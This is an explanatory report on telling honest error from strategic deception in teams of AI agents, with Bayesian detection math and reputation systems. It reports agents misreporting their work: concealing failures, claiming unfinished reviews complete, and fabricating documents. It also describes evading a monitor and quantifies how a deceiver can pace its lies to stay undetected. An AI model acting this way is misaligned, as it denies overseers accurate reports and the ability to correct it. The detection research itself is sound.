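# Telling honest error from strategic deception in teams of cooperating AI agents

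## Honest error, deception and the cases between

A team of AI agents is a group of language models that divide a job among themselves. Each agent is a model connected to tools that let it open files, run programs and search the web, and the agents coordinate mainly by sending one another messages in ordinary language. No agent sees everything, and one that receives a message usually has to decide whether to rely on it without redoing the work behind it. If it relies on a false message, whatever it does next is based on false information.

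An agent that sends a false message may be mistaken, or it may be misleading its teammates on purpose, and the message can read the same either way. The team's best response depends on which it is. Better information will help a mistaken agent, but a deceptive one may use it to mislead more carefully. A team that takes an honest agent for a deceptive one (a false alarm) throws away good work.

Suppose a coding agent has changed a program, and its only teammate, a testing agent, has to run the program's tests, which are small automatic checks that the program behaves as intended. The testing agent reports that all tests pass, but at least one fails. The coding agent is the *receiver*, the teammate that gets a message and must decide whether to rely on it. There may also be a *monitor*, which is a model, program or person that watches the team without doing its task.

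That report could have four different explanations. The testing agent may have run the tests but misread the log, mistaking a line about the run finishing for one about it succeeding. It may not have run the tests at all, and guessed the result because the change looked sound. It may have used a broken test tool and relayed the tool's false output in good faith. Or it may have seen the failures and hidden them, because a clean report would close the task or earn a higher score.

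### What the agent believed and what it was trying to do

An agent makes an *honest error* when it says something false or does something harmful without knowing the statement is false or the act is harmful, and without trying to mislead. The misread log and the relayed output are both examples.

A *lie* is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made so that it will be believed. This is close to the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), under which a lie need not be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing this to be false. The comrade is in fact there, so the prisoner has lied even though his statement is true. The actual state of the tests therefore does not settle whether the testing agent lied. The traditional definition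 also requires that the speaker take the addressee for a person, which rules out lying to a robot. To say that one agent lied to another, we have to drop that condition.

*Misdirection* is using only true statements to leave another agent with a false belief. The encyclopedia's example is a woman whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She answers truthfully that the ex has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she and the ex went on a date the night before. A testing agent does the same if it reports that every test in one module passes and leaves out the failures, which are all in another module.

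*Strategic deception* means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. The wording follows *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), which distinguishes strategic deception from a model being mistaken and from a model saying something it knows is false without intending to deceive. An agent can deceive strategically through lies or misdirection.

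The words "believed" and "trying" are awkward to apply to a language model. In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed defining both by behavior alone, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates their definitions. An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. An agent *intends* an outcome if it would be content to act differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway. One agent deceives another about a proposition if the first intentionally causes the second's decision, the second has a false belief about the proposition, and the first does not believe the proposition.

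They illustrate this with a small game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it knows which. It either defends or retreats. A target sees the move but not the type, then attacks or holds off. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller scores 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 if its move suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller then scores 1 if it retreats, for making the move that suits its type, and 2 if it defends, for escaping attack. So every signaller defends, and a target that sees one defend still has a 0.9 chance of facing a strong signaller and does best to hold off.

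In the remaining tenth of games, the signaller is weak and the target acts as it would if it had seen strength, so the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller defends whatever its type, so by the definition it does not believe that it is strong. If the target were certain to hold off regardless, a weak signaller would retreat and collect 3, so it defends to influence the target's decision. All three conditions hold, and checking them does not require looking inside the signaller.

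The same test sorts most of the histories of the testing agent. The agent that misread the log would have reported failures had it recognised them, so it believed its report and did not deceive. The agent that hid the failures had seen them, and would presumably have reported them if the task were going to close with full credit whatever it wrote, which suggests deception. The agent that guessed may have been honest about the result but not about the work. If it would have reported failures had it looked, it counts as believing that the tests pass, and does not deceive about the result. But its message also conveys that somebody ran the tests, which it does not believe. If it let the coding agent think so in order to get the change accepted, it deceived the coding agent about whether the tests had been run.

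These distinctions depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances, and a single message gives no information about that. Sahbane and colleagues could check every possible setting of their games by computer, but they warn that this might be intractable for larger problems.

### Definitions that leave intent out

Many researchers prefer to define deception without referring to the agent's state of mind. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, note that it is hard to decide whether AI systems literally have beliefs and desires, and define deception as systematically producing false beliefs to achieve some end other than truth. A later survey with the same main title (2025) explicitly leaves out intention and counts a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to a false belief and to an action that benefits the signaller.

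Experimenters have gone further and compared the agent's report with the record of its work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, write *g* for the task, *τ* for the full record of what the agent did, *R* for its final report, and Φ for a judgement that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. They speak of "upward deception", as when a subordinate misleads a superior, whenever

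Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*),

that is, whenever the report reads as a success and the record is one of failure. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, use a narrower test. An agent overclaims if its final response asserts work that the evidence in its own context contradicts.

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition closer to the ordinary meaning of "deception", without trying to infer motives. It counts a report as deceptive only if outside evidence can establish the truth, the agent had received the truth before reporting, the report materially contradicts it, the contradiction could mislead the recipient, and ordinary mistakes, tool failures and honest disclosures do not explain the case. For coding tasks, the scoring sheet has a separate entry for *strategic* deception, which the judge may mark as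 supported only if there is evidence beyond the deceptive statement itself.

Applied to the four histories, the definitions disagree:

| History | Belief and intention | Report better than record | Contradicted by own context | Knew the truth and contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the log | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guessed | About the work, if it aimed at acceptance | Yes | Yes | Yes, for claiming a check it never made |
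| Relayed false output | No | Yes, if the evaluator knows the real result | No | No |
| Hid the failures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The wider definitions are easy to apply, and they may be the right ones for a coding agent that only needs to know whether it can rely on the report. But they do not identify which agents misled on purpose, so a rate of "deception" measured by Guo and colleagues' inequality can include any number of honest errors.

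### Passive, conditioned and tactical deception

An agent may say something it knows is false without trying to change anyone's beliefs. Smith and colleagues classify deception using a scheme adapted from one that Mitchell and Thompson devised for animals in 1986. Passive deception involves no action. A stick insect, for example, fools predators with its body and cannot stop doing so. Conditioned deception responds to circumstances, but instinct or training is enough to explain it, as when an opossum plays dead or a dog whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. In tactical deception, the deceiver acts in order to influence another's mind. A poker player who bluffs expects the opponent to interpret the bet in a certain way, and would bet differently if that expectation changed.

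Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it carries on, it is probably not tracking what the owner believes. A similar trial for the testing agent would be to tell it that the coding agent will rerun every test. This should change little if the testing agent reports a clean result whenever a task looks nearly done because its training rewarded such reports. But an agent that hides failures because it expects nobody to check would have a reason to stop.

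The trial is harder to interpret when training produced the adaptation. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself. The rewards favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal something, or it might equally have acquired a reflex to write more harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues lean towards the reflex because the training environment was so narrow.

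Conditioned deception therefore falls between honest error and strategic deception. An agent with the failures in its context is hardly ignorant of them, but it may not be trying to mislead the coding agent. This makes it hard for researchers to get labelled examples of strategic deception.

### Guesses, roles, self-persuasion and second-hand lies

The most common awkward case is a guess presented as fact. In one log from Guo and colleagues, an agent looking for the dose of a medicine recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The agent did not know that the dose was wrong, but it knew that it had no source for it. Whether this was a lie depends on which version of the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is used, since one requires the speaker to believe the statement is false and another requires only that the speaker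 not believe it is true. Either way, "honest error" is too kind a description, because the agent hid its uncertainty.

Role-play also makes deception harder to identify. An actor who speaks false lines to an audience that knows it is at a play deceives nobody. Experimenters often put a model into a story, for instance as a trading bot that has acted on an illegal tip and must now answer its manager. Smith and colleagues doubt that a false answer there shows deceptive intent, because the model may take the whole prompt as an instruction to play a deceptive character. That defence is weaker in a working team, because the coding agent does not treat the testing agent's report as fiction. It will merge the faulty change (add it to the shared program) whatever role the testing agent thought it had.

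An agent might also persuade itself that the falsehood is true. In the nearest experiment, Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini model that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini kept to the new identity under ordinary questioning, while models that had taken on openly fictional roles nearly always dropped them when told to stop role-playing. They infer that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed. If so, its false claim to be Qwen was honest. A testing agent that reasons its way from "two tests failed" to "those two do not count" could also come to believe something false, and the change would show in its reasoning trace, if anyone kept it.

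Smyth and colleagues found a related case when they gave a model a single flawed proof and asked it to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, and said it had checked the argument line by line. They tentatively suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one on the page. If so, the approval was an honest error, but the model had no basis for saying it had checked each line.

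Finally, an honest agent can pass on another's lie. If the tool in the relay history were a third agent hiding its own failures, the third agent would be deceiving, but the testing agent would still have made an honest error. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, its model Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (subagents are helpers to which an agent hands part of its task). A claim can also become more certain as agents pass it on. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on an audio fault in which a delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. The final report presented this as the established cause. A receiver that judges only the last sender will sometimes blame an agent that did nothing wrong except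 trust a teammate.

### Concealed failure in ordinary work

Agents can conceal failures even on simple tasks. Guo and colleagues gave eleven widely used models 200 such tasks, each with an obstacle such as a broken file reader or a document that did not exist. The instructions never encouraged lying, and the agents received plain error messages. When the file reader was broken, the agents failed to report the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When the file was readable but lacked the needed information, the average was 76.4%. When an unreadable file had a similarly named decoy beside it, agents answered from the decoy without disclosing the switch in 53.6% of cases. Asked to download and analyse a document that did not exist, they concealed the failure in 60.7% of cases, and in 45% they wrote the document themselves and presented it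 as the download. GPT-5's concealment rate was zero on that last task but 62.5% with the broken reader.

Small changes in wording changed these rates considerably. For three of the worst models, an instruction not to guess and to report anomalies cut the rate of concealment from 63.8% to 25%, from 83.3% to 50% and from 77.5% to 30%. Removing the requirement for a fixed answer format also lowered the rate, in one model from 87.5% to 47.5%. An answer format with no space for "I could not open the file" apparently causes some of the concealment by itself, which is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to deceive.

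Smyth and colleagues removed the obstacles altogether. They asked twelve models to review collections of between 100 and 519 documents, each small enough for the model to read in full, and counted a file as touched if the agent read even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, so about four in five were misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file.

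Their delegation experiment comes closest to testing a team. They ran six models 1,200 times in total, requiring helpers in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half. With helpers, the models left 195 reviews incomplete instead of 342, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. A user would therefore have received fewer misleading reviews overall (183 in 600 runs instead of 276), but the team would have been less candid about the gaps that remained.

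To test whether motive affects how often models deceive, Xu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,532 tasks. Each task has a neutral version and a version with the same facts and tools that adds pressure, a reward, an opportunity to escape checking, or a conflict of goals. With these additions, the average rate of deception across nine models rose from about 10% to 51% in tasks with tools, from about 10% to 37% in coding, and from 31% to 87% in long tasks whose facts changed along the way.

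One of their cases closely resembles that of the testing agent. Claude Opus 5 had to repair a function and was told in the prompt that only work reported as completed would count. It found the fault but changed nothing. It then ran the available tests, which passed, and noted that they never exercised the faulty part. It reported that all tests were passing, which was true but misleading, and that the task was complete, which it had evidence was false. In the neutral version of the task, the agent held the work for review and disclosed that it had not made the repair.

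That contrast is better evidence of deception than any rate of false reports, but it does not establish tactical deception. Some of the added passages come close to instructions to lie. One told the agent to "mark it as completed in the report", and an agent that complies may be following an instruction, as in role-play. Mentions of scores and deadlines could also trigger a learned reflex. When the experimenters combined four inducements, Claude Opus 5 deceived 19.3% of the time instead of 58.7%, and refused more often. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards work for looking complete, whether or not it is. That would make much of this behaviour conditioned, but they did not test the explanation.

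Outside the laboratory the pattern is milder but still common. Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. They separately classified 339 such claims, all from cases where a user objected and the agent then conceded, and found that 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent had filtered a code checker's output down to a line giving the number of files checked, and reported "All clean"; a later check found an error. The agent appears to have misread the log, but the researchers did not try to establish why any agent had reported as it did. For another 56 disputed claims, they could not determine even the state of the work from the surviving records.

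## What a record of false reports can show

A receiver usually has more than one message from a teammate. If the coding agent has worked with the same testing agent for a month, it can compare each old report with what turned out to be true and ask what kind of agent would have produced that record. Honest and deceptive agents both make false reports, but perhaps at different rates and on different tasks.

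### Weighing two explanations

Suppose 1 testing agent in 100 is deceptive. An honest agent makes a false report on 10% of tasks, and a deceptive one makes a false report on 40% of the tasks where doing so benefits it. If a testing agent has just made a false report on such a task, how likely is it to be deceptive?

If 10,000 agents each do one such task, the 100 deceptive agents make 40 false reports and the 9,900 honest ones make 990. Only 40 of the 1,030 false reports, or about 4%, come from deceptive agents. Deceptive agents make false reports four times as often, but honest agents make nearly all of them because there are so many more honest agents.

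The general method is Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a hypothesis after an observation. Write *D* for "the agent is deceptive", *H* for "the agent is honest" and *E* for the observation. Then

P(*D* | *E*) / P(*H* | *E*) = [P(*D*) / P(*H*)] × [P(*E* | *D*) / P(*E* | *H*)].

The left side is the odds of deception after the observation, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The last bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the agent is deceptive than if it is honest. A false report here has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.1 = 4, so odds of 1 to 99 become 4 to 99.

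If one report's errors do not affect the next, each new report multiplies the odds of deception again. The probability of deception is 14% after two false reports in a row, 39% after three, and 72% after four. Each true report multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, so it takes three or four true reports to cancel one false one.

Even a deceptive agent will seldom produce four false reports in a row, because it reports truthfully on most tasks. To estimate how long a mixed record must be, we can take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Starting from 1 to 99, the combined likelihood ratio has to reach 19 × 99 = 1,881, whose natural logarithm is about 7.54. If the agent is deceptive, each task adds on average

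0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln(2/3) ≈ 0.31.

Dividing 7.54 by 0.31 gives about 24 tasks. (The true average is slightly higher, because the last false report usually carries the total past the mark.)

The starting figure of 1 in 100 matters most when the record is short. After four false reports, the probability of deception is 97% if 1 agent in 10 is deceptive, but only 20% if 1 in 1,000 is. Nobody has a good estimate of how common deceptive agents are at work. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X and identified 698 incidents related to scheming, by which they mean covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what users or developers want. This count cannot supply a starting probability, because people tend to post the sessions that alarmed them and we do not know how many ordinary sessions went unposted.

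To calculate the likelihood ratio, we also need to know how often the evidence appears with deceptive agents and how often it appears with honest ones. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had four copies of one model run a kitchen together in a video game. Hidden instructions made one of them, Player 2, break the team's working arrangements about 30% of the time. The teammates corrected Player 2 at some point in at least 88% of these episodes. If they also corrected an honest Player 2 in 80% of episodes, a rate of 88% would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Long records do not guarantee a high ratio either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave AI-assisted human auditors 90 minutes with the full record of a research project. The auditors separated sabotage from honest work so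 poorly that, by the paper's calculation, only about 1.6% of flagged projects would be sabotaged if 1 in 100 of all projects were.

### How a careful deceiver stays hidden

If the deceptive agent makes false reports on only 15% of the tasks where they benefit it, a false report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a true one about 0.94. The average task then adds 0.012 instead of 0.31, so reaching 95% takes about 600 tasks. The agent is harder to detect, but it makes only 5 more false reports per 100 tasks than an honest agent would, instead of 30 more.

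To put this generally, let *p* be the honest error rate and *p* + *δ* the deceiver's. The average evidence per task is

(*p* + *δ*) ln[(*p* + *δ*)/*p*] + (1 − *p* − *δ*) ln[(1 − *p* − *δ*)/(1 − *p*)],

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two patterns of behaviour, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. When *δ* is small, it is close to

*δ*² / [2*p*(1 − *p*)].

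If all false reports do equal harm, the extra damage per task is proportional to *δ*, but the evidence from each task is proportional to *δ*². A deceiver that halves its extra false reports therefore does half the extra damage per task and takes about four times as long to detect.

This is only partly reassuring, because a careful deceiver also has more time before it is detected. In the example, the agent whose reports are false 40% of the time makes about 7 extra false reports before the probability that it is deceptive reaches 95%, while the agent whose reports are false 15% of the time makes about 30. To stay below 95% over *N* tasks, a deceiver has to keep *δ* smaller as *N* grows, and its total of extra false reports rises only with the square root of *N*. Over 10,000 tasks it could make roughly 117, in addition to the 1,000 that an honest agent would make.

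Engineers have studied the same trade-off for attackers who falsify the sensor readings of a machine or a power network. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) explains that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between readings under attack and normal readings determines how likely a detector is to notice the attack. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) proves that an attack is completely undetectable only if this divergence is zero, meaning that the false readings are statistically identical to normal ones. It then examines how much damage an attacker can do at a given level of stealth.

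Honest mistakes make deception harder to detect. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) showed this for insiders whose announcements move the price of an asset. An honest insider's information is sometimes wrong, so an opportunist can mislead the market repeatedly without ever being fully found out. The same effect appears in the formula as the term *p*(1 − *p*), so making honest agents more reliable also makes deceptive ones easier to find. If honest testing agents erred on 1% of tasks instead of 10%, it would take about 130 tasks instead of 600 to reach 95% for a deceiver that added the same five percentage points.

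However, the trade-off depends on counting the right things. Suppose an honest testing agent makes false reports on 10% of tasks, while a deceptive one benefits from a false report on one task in five. If the deceptive agent makes false reports on 40% of those tasks and 2.5% of the others, its overall rate is also 10%. A single tally of errors would never reveal the deception, but separate tallies for the two kinds of task would quickly show the difference. One false report that lets a dangerous change into a payment system may also do more harm than a hundred about spelling in the documentation, and a deceiver that makes very few can choose where to make them.

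### Faults that look like deception

The calculation so far assumes that every agent is either deceptive or honest with a 10% error rate. A real team may also include honest agents with a lasting fault, such as a broken test tool or a habit of misreading one kind of log. Suppose that out of 100 agents, 1 is deceptive, 5 are honest but faulty, and 94 are honest and sound, and that the faulty agents give false reports on 40% of these tasks, the same rate as the deceptive one. An agent that gives four false reports in a row then has about a 16% chance of being deceptive and a 79% chance of being honest but faulty.

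A longer record does not help either. The deceptive agent and the faulty ones are equally likely to produce any given report, true or false, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1. The probability of deception never rises above 1 in 6, however many false reports accumulate. The error rate can show that an agent is unreliable, but showing deception requires some feature of the errors that a fault would not produce.

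Errors from a fault also tend to come in runs. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's outputs form a dependent process and should not be treated as isolated predictions. If a test tool breaks on Monday, the testing agent's reports may be false all week, and multiplying by 4 for each one would count the same fault repeatedly. Suppose that an honest agent that has just made a false report has an 80% chance of making another, because the fault usually persists, while the deceiver's chance stays at 40%. The second false report then has a likelihood ratio of one half and lowers the probability of deception from 4% to 2%.

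Over enough reports, even a sound agent will have a bad streak, and a monitor that recalculates after every report may judge the agent at its worst point. *E-valuator* (2025) addresses this problem with a sequential test, which is designed to be checked at every step. A verifier (a model that judges the work so far) scores each of the agent's steps, and the program keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of those scores in failed runs divided by their probability in successful runs. It raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds 1/*α*. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that if the two score distributions are known, the chance that a successful run ever sets off the alarm is at most *α*, however long the run continues.

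With *α* at 5%, the alarm sounds at a ratio of 20. If the testing agent's record reached that ratio, the probability of deception would be only 17%, because deceptive agents were rare to begin with. Most alarms can therefore be false even when the rate of false alarms is low. *E-valuator* also compares correct runs with incorrect ones, not honest runs with deceptive ones, so a broken tool could trigger the alarm as easily as a lie.

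### Which tasks the errors fall on

A deceiver has reasons to report falsely on some tasks and not on others, so the way its false reports are spread across tasks can distinguish it from a faulty agent with the same error rate. This evidence is less reliable because honest errors are also spread unevenly.

The errors in an honest agent's reports will tend to make its work look finished, so a record of such errors is limited evidence of a motive to deceive. An agent that misreads test logs at random may see false failures as often as false passes, but a false failure sends it back to look again, and it then finds its mistake, whereas a false pass ends the job. Of the disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. If honest errors favoured the agent in that proportion, and a deceiver's errors always did, each error in the agent's favour would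 contribute a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 towards deception.

Errors that become more frequent as the stakes rise are also suspicious, since a deceiver gains more from them, but high-stakes tasks are often harder too. Suppose an honest agent errs on 5% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones. If 80% of high-stakes tasks are hard, but only 20% of low-stakes ones, it will err on 21% of the former and 9% of the latter even if it ignores the stakes. Comparing tasks of equal difficulty would remove the difference, but a team seldom knows how hard each task was. Temptation and difficulty can rise together even in experiments. *LH-Deception* (2025) simulates an agent working through a long series of tasks under a supervisor, with an auditor reviewing the whole history afterwards. The simulation includes events that make it difficult to stay consistent and also make deception more attractive than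 admitting failure. An agent that contradicts itself after such an event might have lost track rather than lied.

A deceiver should also stop when it expects to be caught, so errors that disappear under observation may be the strongest evidence of deception. But being told that somebody will check can make an honest agent more careful, just as Guo and colleagues' instruction not to guess reduced concealment. An observer may also correct mistakes before they reach the final report, or choose to watch the tasks with the clearest instructions. The evidence is strongest if the team picks the watched tasks at random and records the agent's first report.

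A record of false statements would miss deception through vagueness or misdirection. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which impostors try to avoid exposure by the rest of the crew. The agents playing impostors deceived mainly by being vague and seldom told outright lies.

Other scoring methods count too much as deception. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents announce a contribution to the group and then decide what to give. The experimenters count a deception whenever the two amounts differ by more than 5 game tokens or by 25% of the stated amount. The margin allows for rounding and for phrases like "about 15", but an agent that sincerely changed its mind would still count as a deceiver.

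### Finding a saboteur in a trivia team

*Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise a saboteur from its record. It used games from an earlier experiment, *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), in which 25 teams of three university students each played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. The students answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, and discussed the question. Each student then divided "influence points" among the three students and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to whoever had been right. The students learned the correct answer after every round.

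For the first 10 rounds, the assistant answered correctly 75% of the time. For the last 15, it tried to lower the team's score. A planning program predicted how far the students would trust the assistant and decided when it should lie. When it lied, it sided with the student who had been most accurate so far, provided that student was wrong this time. To keep the planning simple, the experimenters had the assistant answer correctly whenever all three students were right and incorrectly whenever all three were wrong. The students learned to give the assistant fewer points, but only after it had done much of its damage.

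Musaffar and colleagues gave the records of these games to several OpenAI models and asked whether the assistant was malicious. Each record contained the students' chat, everyone's answers and the division of points, but not the questions. The assistant never chatted, so the models could not judge it by its wording. The researchers warned the models that honest assistants do worse on hard questions. In some trials, they also told them that a malicious assistant may give itself away by siding with the players who are wrong when the team is split.

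The models judged stretches of 10 rounds, 5 rounds or a single round. Half of the longer stretches came from the helpful phase and half from the malicious one, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

| Model | 10 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, asked to reason | 69.4% | – |
| GPT-4o, asked to reason | 51.2% | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini, not asked to reason | – | 50.0% |
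| GPT-4.1-mini after fine-tuning, not asked to reason | – | 82.6% |

Halving the record made little difference to the better models, but the weaker ones tended to call everything benign. Without reasoning, GPT-4.1-mini judged every 5-round stretch helpful. On single rounds, no model flagged anything until it was fine-tuned (trained further on examples of the task). Fine-tuning on 50 labelled stretches brought GPT-4.1-mini up to the level of the larger models on 5 rounds.

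Fifty training examples from three teams had a larger effect on single rounds. With them, GPT-4.1-mini caught every attack in the other 22 teams, but it also flagged 17.8% of the rounds without an attack. To reduce these false alarms, Musaffar and colleagues tried calling an assistant malicious only after several flagged rounds. Accuracy peaked at about 78% with a threshold of three flagged rounds.

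The fine-tuned model probably did not learn to recognise intent. Musaffar and colleagues write that the models did not see the correct answers, but the instructions reproduced in their paper list the correct option for each round. The assistant attacked in 260 of the 375 rounds of the malicious phase. If an attack was just a wrong answer, a rule that flagged every wrong answer would catch all 260. It would also flag the honest errors, which occurred in about a quarter of the 250 helpful rounds, and so raise false alarms in 17% of the rounds without an attack. The fine-tuned model performed almost exactly as this rule would.

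The same figures suggest that counting wrong answers would have worked at least as well on longer stretches. If rounds were independent, calling the assistant malicious whenever it gave five or more wrong answers in ten would be right about 93% of the time, compared with 82% for the best model. However, Musaffar and colleagues report that simple heuristics do not easily identify the attack. The 93% estimate may also be too high, because the assistant lied more towards the end of the game, so some stretches would contain fewer lies.

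The order of the phases is also a problem, because the malicious phase always followed the helpful one and no team played rounds 11 to 25 with an honest assistant. A model could therefore score well by picking up signs of late play, such as students who knew one another better or were already wary of the assistant. Giving some teams an honest assistant throughout would have shown how much this mattered.

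The experiment also lacks an honest assistant that errs as often as the malicious one, which it would need to test whether models can tell deception from error. The saboteur answered wrongly in 260 of 375 rounds, so it was right about 31% of the time, hardly better than guessing among four options. An honest assistant whose information source had failed might do equally badly. It would not side with a wrong student on purpose, but it would probably err more when the students were split, because they tend to disagree about hard questions. The experiment therefore shows that models can often tell a fairly reliable assistant from a saboteur, but it does not show whether they could tell the saboteur from an honest assistant that was wrong as often.

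Even at face value, 82% accuracy is modest evidence. If a model is right 82% of the time about both honest and malicious assistants, it is about 4.6 times as likely to flag a malicious assistant as an honest one. Where 1 assistant in 100 is malicious, a flag raises the probability that an assistant is malicious from 1% to about 4%, roughly what one false report did for the testing agent.

Musaffar and colleagues attribute the tendency to call everything benign to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing too readily, extended here to other machines. The tendency has a less troubling explanation on single rounds. The saboteur gave wrong answers only about 2.8 times as often as the honest assistant, so if sabotage is assumed to be rare, one wrong answer is more likely to be an honest error. That reasoning does not justify labeling every 5-round stretch benign when half are malicious.

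The kitchen experiment produced the opposite error. When Heo and colleagues told agents to identify who was causing each breakdown, teams with no misaligned member began to treat ordinary variation as a teammate's failure, and their output fell from 8.0 soups to 5.0. The same instruction raised output from 2.7 soups to 4.8 in teams where Player 2 kept putting ingredients in inconvenient places. On those figures, the instruction would raise average output only if more than about 59% of teams contained such a player.

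## Reputation scores for agents

Few receivers will work through Bayes' rule for every message. It is simpler to keep a *reputation score*, a number that summarises an agent's past conduct and helps others decide how much to rely on it. Auction sites such as eBay were the first websites to use these scores. Buyers and sellers rate one another after each sale, and strangers check the ratings before trading. Researchers have since adapted the scores to teams of language models. A coding agent can learn from a score that a testing agent's reports are often false, but most scores don't reflect why they are false.

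### Counting good and bad outcomes

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, worked out a score that needs only two counts. If a testing agent has made *r* true reports and *s* false ones, its score is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

An agent with seven true reports and one false one scores (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.8. This score is the average of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible long-run rate of true reports is, given the record so far. The added 1 and 2 come from assuming at the start that every rate is equally plausible. A new agent therefore begins at 0.5, and its first true report raises its score to 0.67 rather than 1.

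The curve narrows as the record grows, but a receiver that sees only the score can't tell how narrow the curve is. An agent with three true reports and no false ones scores 0.8, as does an agent with 79 true reports and 19 false ones.

Agents change, so old evidence may mislead. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply both counts by a forgetting factor *λ*, between 0 and 1, before adding each new outcome. Suppose a testing agent makes 45 true reports and then 5 false ones. With *λ* = 1, which forgets nothing, it scores 0.88. With *λ* = 0.9 it scores 0.57, because the recent failures count for more. Had the five false reports come first, it would score 0.91. The drawback is that the score then depends mostly on a short run of recent reports. At *λ* = 0.9 the two counts never add up to more than 10, so even a perfect agent stays below 0.92. After the five false reports, 22 true ones in a row would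 raise the score from 0.57 back to 0.88.

The coding agent can also use other agents' experience. If a reviewing agent has worked with the testing agent on different tasks, the coding agent can simply add the reviewer's counts to its own. But it should give less weight to a reviewer that it has little reason to trust. If the coding agent has had *R* good experiences with the reviewer and *S* bad ones, Jøsang and Ismail replace the reviewer's count *r* with

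2*Rr* / [(*S* + 2)(*r* + *s* + 2) + 2*R*],

and treat its count *s* in the same way. Suppose the reviewer has been right 18 times and wrong twice, and it has seen the testing agent make nine true reports and one false one. Those ten reports then count as only 3.9 true and 0.4 false. Ratings from a reviewer with no record count for nothing.

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, did something similar for a whole network at once. Their setting was file sharing, where computers ("peers") download files directly from one another and some peers hand out fakes. Each peer divides its trust among the peers that have served it well. The trust that the network places in peer *i* is then

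*t*ᵢ = (1 − *a*) Σⱼ *c*ⱼᵢ *t*ⱼ + *a* *p*ᵢ,

where *c*ⱼᵢ is the share of peer *j*'s trust that goes to peer *i*, so a rating counts for more if the network trusts the rater. Because every peer's trust depends on everybody else's, the program repeats the calculation until the values settle. The last term reserves a fraction *a* of all trust for a few peers that the designers trust from the start. Without it, a ring of malicious peers could praise one another and keep all the trust that flowed to them.

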